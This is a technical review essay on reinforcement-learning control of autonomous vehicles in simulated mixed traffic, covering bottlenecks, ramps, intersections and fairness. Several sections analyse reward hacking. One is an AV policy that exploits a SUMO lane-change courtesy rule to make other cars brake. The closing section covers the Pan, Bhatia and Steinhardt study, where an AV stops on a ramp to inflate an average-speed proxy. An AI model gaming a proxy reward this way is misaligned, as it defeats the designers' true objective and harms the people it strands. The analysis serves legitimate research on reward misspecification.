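Yan and colleagues also changed the simulated drivers without retuning the rule. The rule helped every time, by 10 to 27 per cent. The gain was smallest with drivers who accelerate and brake gently, probably because a group of them takes longer to get moving from near standstill.

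### AVs as ramp meters

A ramp meter is a traffic light on a slip road that lets cars onto a motorway at a controlled rate. Vinitsky and colleagues describe autonomous vehicles (AVs) as mobile ramp meters. When 3,500 vehicles an hour tried to enter their bottleneck, 1,550 an hour got through when all the drivers were human. The best policies raised this to 1,817 with 5 per cent AVs and 2,034 with 40 per cent, gains of 17 and 31 per cent (the paper's summary gives slightly higher figures, 20 and 33).

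With 40 per cent AVs, the learned policies did as well as a real traffic light controlled by ALINEA, a standard ramp-metering method. ALINEA counts the vehicles in the bottleneck and lengthens the red phase when there are too many. Vinitsky and colleagues also wrote a version of ALINEA for AVs, but it did much worse than the learned policies despite extensive tuning.

AVs control traffic less finely than the traffic light in this experiment, which could release two cars at a time. An AV that sets off also releases all the human drivers behind it, up to the next AV. These groups average 20 vehicles when 5 per cent of vehicles are AVs, and 10 vehicles when 10 per cent are. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a bottleneck that jams when more than 11 vehicles are inside. With 10 per cent AVs, only one group can go at a time, but with 20 per cent the groups average five vehicles, so two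 can go together.

The right waiting time therefore depends on how common AVs are. A policy trained with 10 per cent AVs performed noticeably worse with 40 per cent. Training one policy on a random mix of proportions mostly solved this, though it reduced outflow somewhat in some cases.

Restrictions on the policy may speed up learning, but they do not account for the AVs holding back. Vinitsky and colleagues let the policy control AVs only on the stretch before the merge, and scaled its outputs so that hard braking was likely from the start of training. Yan and colleagues did neither, and their AVs still learned to hold back. Their policy performed about as well on average as an earlier method that restricted control in this way, better at low inflows and worse at high ones.

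The capacity drop also does not depend on a single model of human driving. Yan and colleagues used the IDM, while Vinitsky and colleagues used SUMO's default model, in which each driver goes as fast as possible while still able to stop if the car ahead brakes fully. Both studies, however, ran in SUMO. Metering can recover only the capacity that a jam would have destroyed, so if the drop on a real road is smaller than the drop of about a third in these simulations, the benefit will be smaller too.

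Lane changing is a more immediate problem. Vinitsky and colleagues disabled it for training and most of their tests. When they allowed it, human drivers moved into whichever lane was flowing, and the AVs lost much of their control over the inflow, especially when AVs were rare. Cars in SUMO change lanes instantly, so the simulation probably exaggerates the loss. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest painting lines that forbid lane changes before the bottleneck, which would be cheap, but the method would then require a change to the road.

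### Making room before a ramp

On Yan and colleagues' third road, 300 vehicles an hour join a single-lane motorway from a ramp. AVs make up 10 per cent of the motorway cars, and humans drive every vehicle on the ramp. Without AVs, each merging car forces a motorway driver to brake, and the braking grows into stop-and-go waves.

The AVs learned to slow the motorway traffic well before the ramp. This thins the traffic reaching the merge, so cars from the ramp can join without bringing anyone nearly to a halt. Drivers lose some speed early but avoid a larger slowdown at the merge.

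The derived policy holds distant AVs to one target speed, and the same speed worked best at every inflow. If the road ahead is congested, the target drops to zero until the congestion eases. The derived policy produced about the same outflow as the learned policy, but it requires a count of the cars ahead of the AV, while the learned policy uses only information about the AV's neighbours.

In a similar merge from the benchmarks by Vinitsky and colleagues, 10 per cent AVs raised the average speed from 7.4 to 15.0 m/s. Yan and colleagues note that earlier ramp experiments rewarded cars for approaching a speed that the researchers had picked by hand. Yan and colleagues rewarded only outflow, so their result is stronger evidence that holding back is useful in itself.

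### A traffic light made of cars

The fourth road layout is a crossing of two single-lane roads, each with traffic in both directions and no turning. Human drivers again took turns, one car at a time. When 33 per cent of the cars were AVs, cars crossed in groups, and AVs on opposite sides learned to go at the same time, much as they would under a green light.

The derived policy here gives the two roads alternating green phases of fixed length, tuned for each level of traffic. An AV stops if its road has a red phase, and goes on green once any human drivers still crossing have cleared the junction. This policy sometimes lapsed into letting cars through one by one from alternating roads, and it did not match the learned policy's outflow. Comparing the AVs to a traffic light is therefore an incomplete description of what they had learned.

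In *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, Yan and Wu (2021) rewarded outflow and penalised collisions. In one of their runs, 1,000 vehicles an hour arrived from one road and 700 from the other, and cars from the busier road crossed in larger groups. A fixed timetable can produce the same split but cannot adjust to the cars that are waiting.

Yan and Wu compared their AVs with traffic lights whose timing they had optimised for each level of traffic. They treated the lights' performance as an upper limit, because a light can act at any moment and an AV only when it is near the front. On crossings of one-way roads, the AVs came close to this limit and did best when they made up a third of traffic. When they made up 10 per cent, there were sometimes only three on the roads, too few to control a crossing. At 100 per cent, there were about 30 to coordinate, and training became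 harder. A crossing with traffic from four directions worked better with 50 per cent AVs than with 33 per cent.

Real junctions have more lanes and allow turning. In *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) reconstructed several from Colorado Springs, using the city's traffic data, and removed the traffic lights. Each AV decides only whether to stop at the entrance or go. With no AVs, congestion formed at 200 vehicles an hour. With 5 per cent AVs, it was prevented even at the real demand of 700. Average waiting time was shorter than with traffic lights only when more than 60 per cent of vehicles were AVs.

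A few AVs can thus prevent gridlock, but most vehicles must be AVs before they can replace a working traffic light. Covering for lights during a power cut is therefore a more plausible first use than removing them. Wang and colleagues simulated a power cut in which AVs took over from the failed lights and kept traffic moving. *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines both methods in one network, with lights controlling some junctions and AVs controlling others.

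*Analyzing Behaviors of Mixed Traffic via Reinforcement Learning at Unsignalized Intersections* (Sarker, 2023) tested the traffic-light comparison on Wang and colleagues' method. Queue lengths in different directions rose and fell together more than under fixed lights. Sarker takes this as a sign of coordination, but an attempt to show that the AVs' decisions caused the changes was inconclusive. Groups of one to three cars were also more common than under real lights. Sarker counts this as support for the comparison, but groups that small look more like traffic at an efficient stop sign.

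### When a stopped AV is a fault

Stopping at a bottleneck can produce the best or the worst results. In Vinitsky and colleagues' training runs, AVs that metered the inflow well earned an average reward of about 10, those that drove straight in earned just over 8, and those that mostly stood still earned less than 2.

Standing still can nevertheless be a stable outcome of training, even when every AV has the same reward. Vinitsky and colleagues explain this with a game for two cars in front of a bottleneck. If both go, they cause congestion, and each receives a reward of 1. If one goes and the other waits, traffic flows freely and the outflow is worth 2. If neither goes, the outflow is zero. The complication is that a car stops receiving rewards once it has left the road, so a car that goes alone does not benefit from the good result. The first car's reward is then:

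| | Second car goes | Second car waits |
|---|---|---|
| First car goes | 1 | 0 |
| First car waits | 2 | 0 |

Neither car does worse by waiting than by going, so they can both wait indefinitely. The reward measures outflow, which is exactly what the designers want, but each car stops collecting it too early. This is a flaw in the objective, unrelated to the physics of merging.

The researchers removed the incentive by sending each departing car back to the entrance during training, so that it kept receiving rewards. In the tests, they let cars leave for good, in case the policy had learned to exploit the loop.

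A queue behind a stopped AV is therefore a fault only if other cars don't use the space the AV leaves free, or if the AV doesn't move off when its turn comes. At Yan and colleagues' bottleneck and crossing, other cars use the space and the AVs move off in turn. The ramp car discussed later is at fault because it never merges.

### Who does the waiting

Higher outflow can benefit even the drivers whom an AV holds up. A driver with 200 cars ahead in the queue for the bottleneck waits 7.7 minutes when all the traffic is human and outflow is 1,550 vehicles an hour, but 5.9 minutes when 40 per cent of the vehicles are AVs and outflow is 2,034 an hour. The first drivers whom the AVs stop do not benefit, because they would have got through before any jam formed.

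This assumes that cars leave in the order they arrived. An AV that lets a group from the next lane go first changes that order, and some drivers can lose more from the change than they gain from the faster flow. *Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows* (Ghori, Adil and colleagues, 2025) measures fairness at a crossing where every vehicle is autonomous by counting the pairs of vehicles that leave in the reverse of their arrival order. It also adds fairness constraints to the program that schedules the crossing.

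Cars on quiet side roads lose the most, because a policy that maximises outflow gains little by serving a road with three cars on it. Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, measured this neglect at 18 junctions in Colorado Springs. Their measure was the longest period, within a 500-second window, during which the average wait on some approach stayed above one minute. They compared the method of Wang and colleagues with their own, which penalises AVs when queues on the eight approaches differ in length. Their method can also reroute AVs towards junctions that have too few of them.

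| Longest neglect of an approach | 40% AVs | 60% AVs | 90% AVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 437 s | 270 s | 375 s |
| Islam and Li | 243 s | 229 s | 140 s |
| Islam and Li, with rerouting | 281 s | 177 s | 70 s |

Under Wang and colleagues' method, the neglect was worse with 90 per cent AVs than with 60 per cent. Giving a policy designed for efficiency more cars to control does not make it fairer. Average waits do not show this neglect, since with traffic lights the average was only 7.1 seconds even though at least one approach was neglected for the entire 500 seconds.

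Fairness did not appear to lengthen waits overall, since average waits were also shorter under Islam and Li's method than under Wang and colleagues' method. But Islam and Li also added a warning signal and penalty for risky entries, and their comparison does not separate the effect of this addition from that of the fairness change. The traffic lights also look badly timed if cars on one approach can be kept waiting throughout, so the improvement over them is weak evidence that the method would help at well-run junctions.

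Making AVs treat lanes more fairly at a bottleneck reduced outflow. In *Fairness and Robustness of Mixed Autonomous Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary student project from 2021, Athalye, Hwang and Nayak found that AVs trained for outflow blocked some lanes to keep another one fast. They then added a penalty for differences in average speed between lanes. With lane changing disabled, the outflow was 1,402 vehicles an hour without AVs, 1,590 with AVs and no penalty, and 1,515 with the penalty, which kept about 60 per cent of the gain. With lane changing allowed, the penalty kept only about a quarter of the gain. Each result comes from a single short training run, so repeat runs may give different figures.

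The choice of penalty probably matters here. Athalye and colleagues penalise any difference in speed at the moment it occurs. This discourages one lane from moving while another waits, even if the lanes take turns, so a traffic light would score badly. Islam and Li instead penalise unequal queues, so AVs can hold one stream and then another as long as no queue grows much longer than the rest.

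## One car that steadies two lanes by signalling or weaving

On a single-lane ring, one AV can steady all the other cars because none can overtake it. If there is a second lane, drivers in it don't follow the AV, so waves can grow there however smoothly the AV drives.

Two studies have found different ways for one AV to steady both lanes. In a SUMO experiment by Yan and colleagues, a learned policy did it by flashing its turn signal, which worked through a courtesy rule in the simulator. *Hybrid System Stability Analysis of Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Li, Dong and Wu, 2023) analyses an AV that does it by moving back and forth between the lanes, filling and opening gaps.

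### Two rewards and an extra lane

Yan and colleagues put 44 cars on a two-lane ring between 240 and 260 metres long, equivalent to two of their single-lane rings side by side. One car in the outer lane was an AV, and simulated humans drove the other 43. Only the AV could change lanes. It observed its own speed and lane, and the speeds and distances of the nearest cars ahead and behind in both lanes. Its policy chose an acceleration and a target lane ten times a second.

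The researchers trained one policy to maximise the AV's own speed and another to maximise the average speed of all 44 cars. These two rewards had led to the same behaviour on the single-lane ring, but the results differed on two lanes. Both AVs settled at a constant speed in the outer lane. The AV trained on its own speed removed the waves from that lane, while the inner lane stayed jammed. With the AV trained on average speed, the waves in the inner lane faded too. This AV only flashed its turn signal, without ever moving into the inner lane, and the cars there adjusted their speed.

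The policy rewarded for everyone's speed gave the highest overall average speed at almost every ring length. The AV sometimes travelled more slowly than under the selfish reward, because it damped the waves in its own lane less thoroughly. Faster traffic in the inner lane, which accounts for half of the average, made up for this.

With a second lane, the AV's own speed is therefore a poor proxy reward, because it reflects only half of the traffic.

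### Why a turn signal slows the next lane

Yan and colleagues call the signalling an exploit of a flaw in SUMO but don't name the rule involved. The most likely candidate is SUMO's treatment of blocked lane changes. According to a reply in a 2020 thread on the SUMO users' mailing list, titled *Cooperative lane-changing*, when a vehicle needs to change lane to stay on its route and cannot, SUMO automatically notifies the vehicles in its way, which may change lane or adjust their speed. The human drivers on Yan and colleagues' ring could not change lane, so they could only adjust their speed.

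Jakob Erdmann gives the timing in *SUMO's Lane-Changing Model* (2015). At each step of the simulation, a vehicle works out a safe speed and combines it with any speed requests left over from lane changing in the previous step. Putting these pieces together, the exploit probably runs as follows:

1. The policy asks for the inner lane.
2. The inner lane has no room, so the AV stays where it is with its signal on.
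3. SUMO sends a speed request to the car in the way.
4. A tenth of a second later, that car takes the request into account and slows down.
5. The policy stops asking, and the car goes back to normal driving.

The AV can thus, in effect, brake a neighbouring car. It can also track that car, because its observation includes the nearest cars in both lanes. If the AV holds the uniform-flow speed and slows any inner-lane car that starts to pull ahead, a gap opens in front of that car and can absorb the next wave. The slowed car would then act as a crude second AV in the inner lane. This explanation of how the signal damps waves is inferred from SUMO's rules, and the flashing light may only be a visible by-product of the requests.

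The mailing-list reply is about lane changes that a vehicle's route requires, but on a ring no route requires one. The account therefore has to assume that SUMO treated the policy's lane-change requests as equally urgent, or that a closely related rule applied.

Crowding on the ring helps explain why the AV signalled instead of changing lanes. With 22 cars in each lane of a 250-metre ring, the gap between two cars in smooth traffic is about 6.4 metres. A 5-metre car that squeezed in would leave less than 1.5 metres in total in front of and behind it, while the simulated drivers' target gap is 2.5 metres even at a standstill. SUMO would block nearly every lane change requested in such traffic. Changing lanes is easier during a wave, because the wave opens wider gaps elsewhere on the ring.

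### The selfish AV flickers too

The AV trained on its own speed also flickered its turn signal frequently, but the waves in the inner lane continued. Yan and colleagues leave the difference between the two signal patterns to future work.

The selfish AV's flickering may be leftover randomness. Nothing in the inner lane affected the speed it was rewarded for, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged requests that SUMO was going to refuse. The other AV's reward rose when it slowed the right car at the right moment, so training could teach it when to make requests. If this is correct, a signal that flashes at random would not calm the inner lane, because the effect depends on the timing of the requests.

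The derived policy, which holds a tuned constant speed and neither signals nor changes lane, gives some evidence that the lane requests matter. Its AV was sometimes faster than the signalling AV, but the average speed of all 44 cars was lower in almost every case, so a constant speed doesn't explain the benefit in the inner lane. However, the derived policy also differs from the learned policy in other ways. Running the learned policy with its lane requests disabled would isolate the effect of those requests.

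### Would real drivers give way?

Yan and colleagues point out that a human driver may also slow down when a car ahead in the next lane tries to move over. Other simulators include this behaviour. In the commercial traffic simulator Vissim, a driver can brake to let a neighbour change lane, according to PTV Group's manual page *Editing the driving behavior parameter Lane change behavior*.

The rule also has a sensible purpose in SUMO. In slides on the lane-changing model, Erdmann describes how vehicles compute the speed changes they need to get past the cars blocking them, and how a mechanism prevents deadlock when two vehicles want to swap lanes. Without such rules, cars would miss their exits or get stuck at the end of a lane.

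SUMO's drivers apparently brake for the hundredth lane-change request as they did for the first, even if the car never moves over. This is doubtful as a model of real drivers, who are likely to stop braking after several such requests and may close the gap to keep the car out. SUMO's drivers also respond within a tenth of a second, and the reward includes no penalty for making requests.

The signalling is therefore a simulator artefact to the extent that it needs drivers who keep yielding however often the AV signals. A single well-timed signal might have a similar effect on a real road, but this experiment can't show how many would be needed. Moving the policy to Vissim would be a limited test, since Vissim could contain the same optimistic assumption about drivers. Retraining the AV among drivers who yield only sometimes, or who ignore a neighbour after a few false signals, would be more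 informative.

### An AV that does change lane

Li and colleagues simulate a two-lane ring road with a circumference of 400 metres. Each lane has 19 simulated human drivers who never change lane. A single AV switches lanes every $T$ seconds, so each lane has 20 cars when the AV is in it and 19 when it is not. Each switch is instantaneous and leaves the AV's speed and position along the road unchanged. All cars have zero length.

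The AV is not a learned policy. The researchers computed its controller from the equations of the model, and the controller uses the position and speed of every car in its lane. The simulated humans follow a version of the Optimal Velocity Model that also responds to the speed of the car ahead:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 0.6\,[V(s)-v] + 0.9\,(v_{\text{ahead}}-v)$$

Here $s$ is the distance to the car ahead, and the best speed $V(s)$ rises from zero at 5 metres to 30 m/s at 35 metres, according to

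$$V(s) = 15\left[1-\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{s-5}{30}\right)\right]$$

When a lane goes from 20 cars to 19, the even spacing rises from 20 to 21.05 metres and the uniform-flow speed from 15 to about 16.65 m/s.

Neither flow lasts without the AV. Small disturbances die out only if the best-speed curve is less steep than a certain limit. Responding to the leader's speed raises that limit from 0.3 to 1.2 per second, but the curve's steepness at these spacings is nearly 1.6, so disturbances still grow.

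### Measuring unevenness

To compare how much the AV steadies one lane with how much it disturbs the other, Li and colleagues measure each lane's disturbance by adding the variance of the distances between cars to the variance of the cars' speeds. Both variances are zero in uniform flow and large in a stop-and-go wave.

Variance compares the cars in a lane with their own average, so it needs no fixed reference. Distance from uniform flow would be a more obvious measure, but uniform flow changes whenever the AV enters or leaves the lane, because the number of cars changes.

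It also makes the cost of a lane change easy to calculate. Suppose that 20 cars are 20 metres apart and the AV leaves. One distance is now 40 metres and the other 18 are still 20. The variance jumps from zero to 19.9. More generally, if the AV is $a$ metres behind one car and $b$ metres ahead of another, and the variance of the distances is $W$ before it leaves, then the jump in that variance is

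$$\frac{W+2ab}{19}-\frac{400^2}{20\times 19^2}$$

The product $ab$ is large when the AV has plenty of room on both sides, and that room becomes one large gap when the AV leaves.

An AV that enters a lane splits one of the distances between cars in two. If it enters halfway between two of 19 evenly spaced cars, it leaves two short distances of 10.5 metres each, and the variance of the distances rises by 10.0. The AV's lower speed adds only about 0.1. If it entered right next to another car, the rise would be about 21, so choosing where to enter can halve the disturbance.

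Variance does not measure how fast the traffic moves. A lane of evenly spaced, stationary cars would score zero. The measure also adds m² to (m/s)², so the relative weight of distance and speed depends on the choice of units. It can show whether waves grow or fade, but it cannot replace travel time as an objective.

### Four switching times

Li and colleagues simulated four values of $T$, each from a disturbed start. In every case, the traffic settled into a cycle that repeated as the AV moved back and forth between the lanes. The table gives the average jump in variance when the AV left a lane and when it entered one.

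| Time in each lane | Jump when the AV leaves | Jump when the AV enters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.45 | 7.15 | Both lanes become smooth |
| 8.5 s | 53.54 | 13.06 | Both lanes are unstable |
| 30 s | 19.32 | 10.42 | Both lanes become smooth |
| 120 s | 18.89 | 6.86 | The lane without the AV becomes unstable |

The first range of stay lengths that gives smooth traffic ends somewhere between 3 and 8.5 seconds. Another begins before 30 seconds and ends before 120, so a longer stay is not consistently better or worse.

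Li and colleagues call the case with the fastest switching a "phantom car", because the AV seems to be in both lanes at once. In the limit of instant switching, the AV returns before anyone reacts and fills exactly the gap it left. The disturbance from its departure and the correction from its return then cancel out.

At three seconds, the two jumps do not quite cancel. Their averages add up to 8.6, far below the 66.6 at 8.5 seconds, and the jump on leaving varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.45.

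At 30 seconds, by contrast, the AV has time to space the cars in its lane almost perfectly evenly before it leaves, so the jumps should match those calculated for evenly spaced cars. The jumps are 19.3 on leaving and 10.4 on entering, close to the calculated 19.9 and about 10.1. This agreement is good evidence for the geometric part of the theory, because the calculations use only the length of the ring, the number of cars and the simulated drivers' best speeds.

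### Following one lane through a cycle

Li and colleagues describe the variance between lane changes with exponential curves fitted to single-lane simulations. While the AV is present, variance shrinks as $e^{-0.2319t}$, halving every 3 seconds. After the AV leaves, variance at first falls as $e^{-0.3115t}$ because the driver behind closes the gap. After 3.5 seconds the instability dominates, and variance grows as $e^{0.0331t}$, doubling about every 21 seconds.

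These rates show how the variance in one lane changes over a 30-second cycle. When the AV leaves an even lane, the variance jumps to 19.9. It falls to 6.7 in the first 3.5 seconds, then climbs to about 16 by the time the AV returns. The AV's arrival raises it to about 26. Thirty seconds of control then reduce it to less than 0.03, so the lane is even again when the AV next leaves.

With a 120-second cycle, the variance in the lane left alone would reach about 320 before the AV returned. (Real growth would level off earlier, since cars cannot go slower than a standstill.) Even from that level, 25 seconds of control would bring the variance below 1. The AV would then spend another 95 seconds in a lane it had already steadied, while the variance grew in the other.

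The same calculation shows no sharp upper limit on $T$. The variance just before the AV returns would be about 27 at 45 seconds and 44 at 60 seconds, so how long the AV can stay away depends partly on how much unevenness the designers accept.

A misprint in the paper affects these figures. The formula for the first 3.5 seconds has a decay rate of 0.3115, but the formula for the variance at the end of that period uses 0.03115. Variance falls to 34 per cent of its starting value in that time with the larger rate, but only to 90 per cent with the smaller one.

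The choice of rate changes the conclusion. With the larger rate, a lane left alone takes 36 seconds to become as uneven again as it was just after the AV left. With the smaller rate, it takes 7 seconds, and the variance more than doubles over a 30-second absence. The larger rate is probably correct, because it fits Li and colleagues' description of a rapid initial fall and agrees better with their finding that both lanes stay smooth at 30 seconds.

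### Why 8.5 seconds fails

With these ordinary rates and the jumps for an even lane, an 8.5-second cycle should work well, with the variance settling into a pattern between about 3 and 23. But both lanes were unstable in the simulation, so something else must happen when the AV stays in a lane for that long.

This happens because the AV calms a lane by first letting the gap ahead of it grow beyond its final size, which gives it room to even out the cars behind, and then narrowing it again. The wide gap absorbs the disturbance, as on the single-lane ring. But if the AV leaves the lane when the gap is widest, a large empty space remains in the traffic.

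Suppose the AV has made a lane of 20 cars, including itself, nearly ready for smooth traffic. It is 35 metres behind the car ahead and 20 metres in front of the car behind, and the rest of the lane is evenly spaced. When the AV leaves, it opens a 55-metre gap among the remaining 19 cars, and the variance of the gaps rises by 52, close to the simulated average of 53.5.

This mechanism is convincing, but the theory did not predict the failure from the fitted rates. Li and colleagues observed that the AV calmed traffic more slowly in the 8.5-second simulation, and they cut the decay rate to a quarter of its usual value for that case only. Their analysis ranks the jumps as high, middle or low but does not derive the figure of 60 that they use for the jump on leaving.

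With those two changes, the variance cycles between about 31 and 91, which does look unstable. The four cases therefore explain simulations the researchers had already seen. A stronger test would be to predict the result for a new switching time, or to find the boundaries of the bad range before simulating it.

The bad range probably also depends on the controller. An AV that opened a smaller gap, or closed it sooner, could leave earlier without disrupting traffic as much. The 8.5-second figure is specific to this AV and these drivers.

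### Closing up before leaving

If the hole causes the damage, an AV that closes the gap ahead before changing lanes should do less harm. This remedy is therefore also a partial test of the explanation.

Li and colleagues designed such an "anticipatory" controller. The AV first evens out the lane as before, then moves closer to the car ahead so that the other 19 cars spread out to the spacing they will need once it has gone. In the extreme case, a zero-length AV would sit directly behind the car ahead. The variance in spacing would be about 21 until the AV left, and the remaining 19 cars would then be evenly spaced.

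A second addition accounts for traffic in the lane the AV enters. Around the planned switching time, the AV waits until it has enough room ahead and behind in that lane and its speed is close to the average there. If these conditions aren't met before a deadline, it switches anyway.

In simulations with 8.5-second and 30-second stays, the anticipatory controller had lower variance than the fixed timetable, both with and without the waiting rule. The improvement at 8.5 seconds supports the idea that the size of the hole matters. Li and colleagues acknowledge that following the car ahead so closely may be unsafe or uncomfortable, and the length of real cars limits how far the AV can close up.

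### What happens if other drivers can change lane

The human drivers in Li and colleagues' study never change lanes, which helps the AV steady traffic in two ways. When the AV leaves a 40-metre gap, nobody from the other lane moves into it, and nobody leaves the AV's lane even though the other lane is faster. In uniform flow, the lane with 19 cars moves about 1.65 m/s faster than the lane with 20, a difference of 11 per cent.

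Drivers who noticed this would move to the lane without the AV until the difference disappeared. Their lane changes could even out the lanes or create new waves, since each would also leave a gap in one lane and fill a gap in the other. The theory covers neither possibility, and Li and colleagues list human lane changes as future work.

Treating lane changes as instant is less of a problem when the AV switches every 30 seconds than when it switches every 3. A real lane change takes a few seconds, so an AV that switched every 3 seconds would spend most of its time between lanes. SUMO's default lane changes are also instant, although Erdmann's description of the model mentions a less mature option for gradual ones.

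Treating cars as having zero length matters more on crowded roads. Li and colleagues' cars have about 20 metres of road each. Those on Yan and colleagues' ring have about 11, and the car itself takes up 5 of them, so weaving would often be physically impossible. The theory therefore applies to roads where the AV can find a gap, which it rarely can in the signalling experiment.

### The comparison with police traffic breaks

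Li and colleagues liken the fast-switching AV to a "traffic break", in which a highway patrol officer weaves across the lanes to hold traffic back. They use the term interchangeably with "rolling roadblock", but the two practices can look different.

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the US government's road agency, recommends rolling roadblocks for short jobs on busy roads. Its *Safely Implementing Rolling Roadblocks for Short-term Highway Construction* describes them as a way to slow or stop traffic for a while upstream of the works. According to further FHWA guidance, the purpose is to provide a gap in the traffic so that a crew can work without a long closure. The American Traffic Safety Services Association's *Guidelines on Rolling Roadblocks for Work Zone Applications* specifies that pacing vehicles close all the lanes.

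A rolling roadblock of this kind uses several vehicles to create an empty stretch of road ahead of them, whereas the theory uses a single AV to even out the traffic around it. The single weaving patrol car moves more like the AV. But holding traffic back is not the same as removing stop-and-go waves, and the theory does not show that a traffic break on an open road removes them.

Li and colleagues note that an AV that switches lanes very frequently prevents other drivers from overtaking. An AV that spends 30 seconds in each lane obstructs them much less. When the other lane is moving 1.65 m/s faster, its cars gain about 50 metres on the AV during each stay, so two or three of them get past. The researchers therefore consider the slower cycle more practical.

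### Did any learned policy weave?

Li and colleagues say their theory explains behaviour that had already emerged from reinforcement learning. They describe an AV that stabilised a two-lane ring "by rapidly switching between the lanes", citing the *Flow* paper and Yan and colleagues' paper, but neither paper reports such a policy.

Yan and colleagues' AV stayed in the outer lane, but its requests for the inner lane came and went quickly, so a record of its lane choices could look like rapid switching. The two-lane experiment in *Flow* had six AVs, which divided themselves between the lanes. Cathy Wu co-wrote all three papers, so the description may refer to an experiment that neither cited paper includes. On the published evidence, however, researchers designed and analysed the weaving strategy, while a policy learned to signal.

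The two strategies may still have something in common, because in both a driver responds to a car that is only partly in the way. A phantom car influences the drivers behind it in both lanes by spending half its time in each, while a signalling AV influences the driver in the next lane without entering it. But the theory derives its results from gaps that open and close as the AV enters and leaves a lane, so it cannot explain how an AV that stays in one lane steadies traffic in the other.

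### Six AVs that split three and three

The experiment in *Flow* is simpler to interpret. Wu and colleagues put 44 cars on a two-lane ring of 230 metres. Six were AVs, which started one behind another in the outer lane. A single learned policy controlled all six AVs' accelerations and lane changes, given the position, speed and lane of every car. The simulated human drivers could also change lanes, following SUMO's rules.

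Three AVs ended up in each lane, and neither lane had stop-and-go waves. The average speed was 3.66 m/s, 6 per cent higher than the 3.45 m/s for uniform flow with human drivers. Wu and colleagues describe the same result on the web page for *Emergent Behaviors in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, saying that a few AVs "balance themselves across the lanes".

This speed is close to the 3.70 m/s that three AVs among 22 cars produced on the single-lane ring of the same length. The two-lane road performed almost like two separate single-lane rings with three AVs each. Assuming 22 cars in each lane, the calculation used for the convoys gives an average gap of about 4.2 metres in front of each AV, slightly more than the 3.9 metres on the single-lane ring. The gain above uniform flow therefore probably comes from closer following, as it did on the single-lane ring.

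The even split makes sense because the reward counts all the cars, and putting all six AVs in the outer lane would let waves form in the inner one. A single AV is enough to calm a lane, so three in each are more than enough, and the policy did not have to learn a way for one car to influence two lanes.

This experiment is also more realistic in one respect than either of the studies with a single AV, because human drivers could change lane. Traffic in the lanes still stayed smooth. But the experiment needed a much larger share of AVs, 14 per cent of the cars instead of about 2, and a policy that requires information about the state of the whole ring.

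### Treating lane changes as a disturbance

Some later researchers train AVs to cope with cars entering from a second lane, rather than to control that lane. One approach trains AVs on a single-lane ring and imitates lane changes by adding and removing cars at random. Each new car appears midway between two others at the traffic's average speed, much like an AV entering a lane in Li and colleagues' model.

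*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses recorded motorway journeys instead of the ring. Its one-lane simulator is much faster than a full simulation of every vehicle. The simulator would otherwise have ignored lane changes, so the researchers added them with a model calibrated on data.

An AV trained in this way has no neighbouring lane during training, so it cannot learn to smooth traffic by signalling to exploit a courtesy rule, or learn to help the next lane. Any benefit to that lane must come from drivers who change lanes of their own accord, and how often they do so depends on the lane-changing model.

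## The car that refuses to merge

In the clearest failure in this field, an AV drives down a ramp towards a motorway, stops before the merge and stays there. An AV that holds others back can still help them, but only if it moves off when its turn comes.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) set out to produce failures like this one to learn when reward hacking appears. For four simulated tasks, they wrote nine proxy rewards, each differing from the true objective in a known way. The traffic task runs in Flow and SUMO. Simulated human drivers, who follow the IDM, travel along a motorway while AVs try to join from a ramp. The policy observes the position and speed of each AV and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it, and sets the AV's acceleration.

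The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles, which sounds similar. Small networks learned to merge, and the motorway traffic slowed slightly to let the AVs in. Larger networks stopped the AVs on the ramp. Drivers on the motorway, who greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging AVs, so average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the people on the ramp never got onto the motorway. The stopped AV also blocks the cars behind it, as Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan point out in *Correlated Proxies* (2024).

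Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) reuse the task in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and list the terms of the two rewards. Both include acceleration and the gaps between vehicles, with the same weights. They differ only in whether the remaining term measures speed or commute time.

### Why average speed rewards a stopped car

In a hypothetical example, 20 cars all merge and travel at 20 m/s, so the proxy, their average speed, is 20 m/s. If two of them instead stop on the ramp and the other 18 speed up to 25 m/s, the average rises by an eighth, to 18 × 25 / 20 = 22.5 m/s.

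More generally, let $v_m$ be the speed when everyone merges, $v_f$ the motorway speed when nobody does, and $s$ the share of cars stuck on the ramp. Blocking the ramp raises the average when

$$(1-s)\,v_f > v_m, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s < 1-\frac{v_m}{v_f}$$

With speeds of 20 and 25 m/s, the break-even share is 20 per cent. If three of 20 cars were stuck, the average speed would still rise. With four stuck it would stay the same, and with five it would fall. If merging slowed the motorway by only 5 per cent, blocking would raise the average only if fewer than 5 per cent of the cars were stuck. The proxy is therefore most dangerous where a quiet ramp joins a busy motorway.

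Commute time behaves differently because it is inversely proportional to speed. Suppose the two ramp cars crawl at 1 m/s instead of stopping. The average speed is then 22.6 m/s, higher than the 20 m/s with merging. But over a kilometre, the 18 fast cars take 40 seconds each and the two slow ones take 1,000, so the average journey takes 136 seconds, compared with 50 with merging. One stuck driver can lower the average speed only so far, because speed cannot fall below zero, but can raise the average commute time without limit.

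Average speed is a fairly safe proxy on a single-lane ring, but on a ramp a car can be left behind.

### Cars that cannot enter the simulation

A simulated ramp has a fixed length. When it is full, SUMO holds new vehicles outside the road network until there is room, and an average taken over the vehicles on the road leaves them out. The share of stuck cars in that average can therefore stay below the break-even 20 per cent, and blocking can keep raising the average, even though more cars keep arriving at the ramp.

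Suppose that ten cars in the invented example have arrived at the ramp and only two fit on it. The average over the cars on the road is still 22.5 m/s. If the other eight are counted as travelling at 0 m/s, the average drops to 450/28, or about 16 m/s, and merging becomes the better choice. Five waiting cars would be enough to reverse the incentive.

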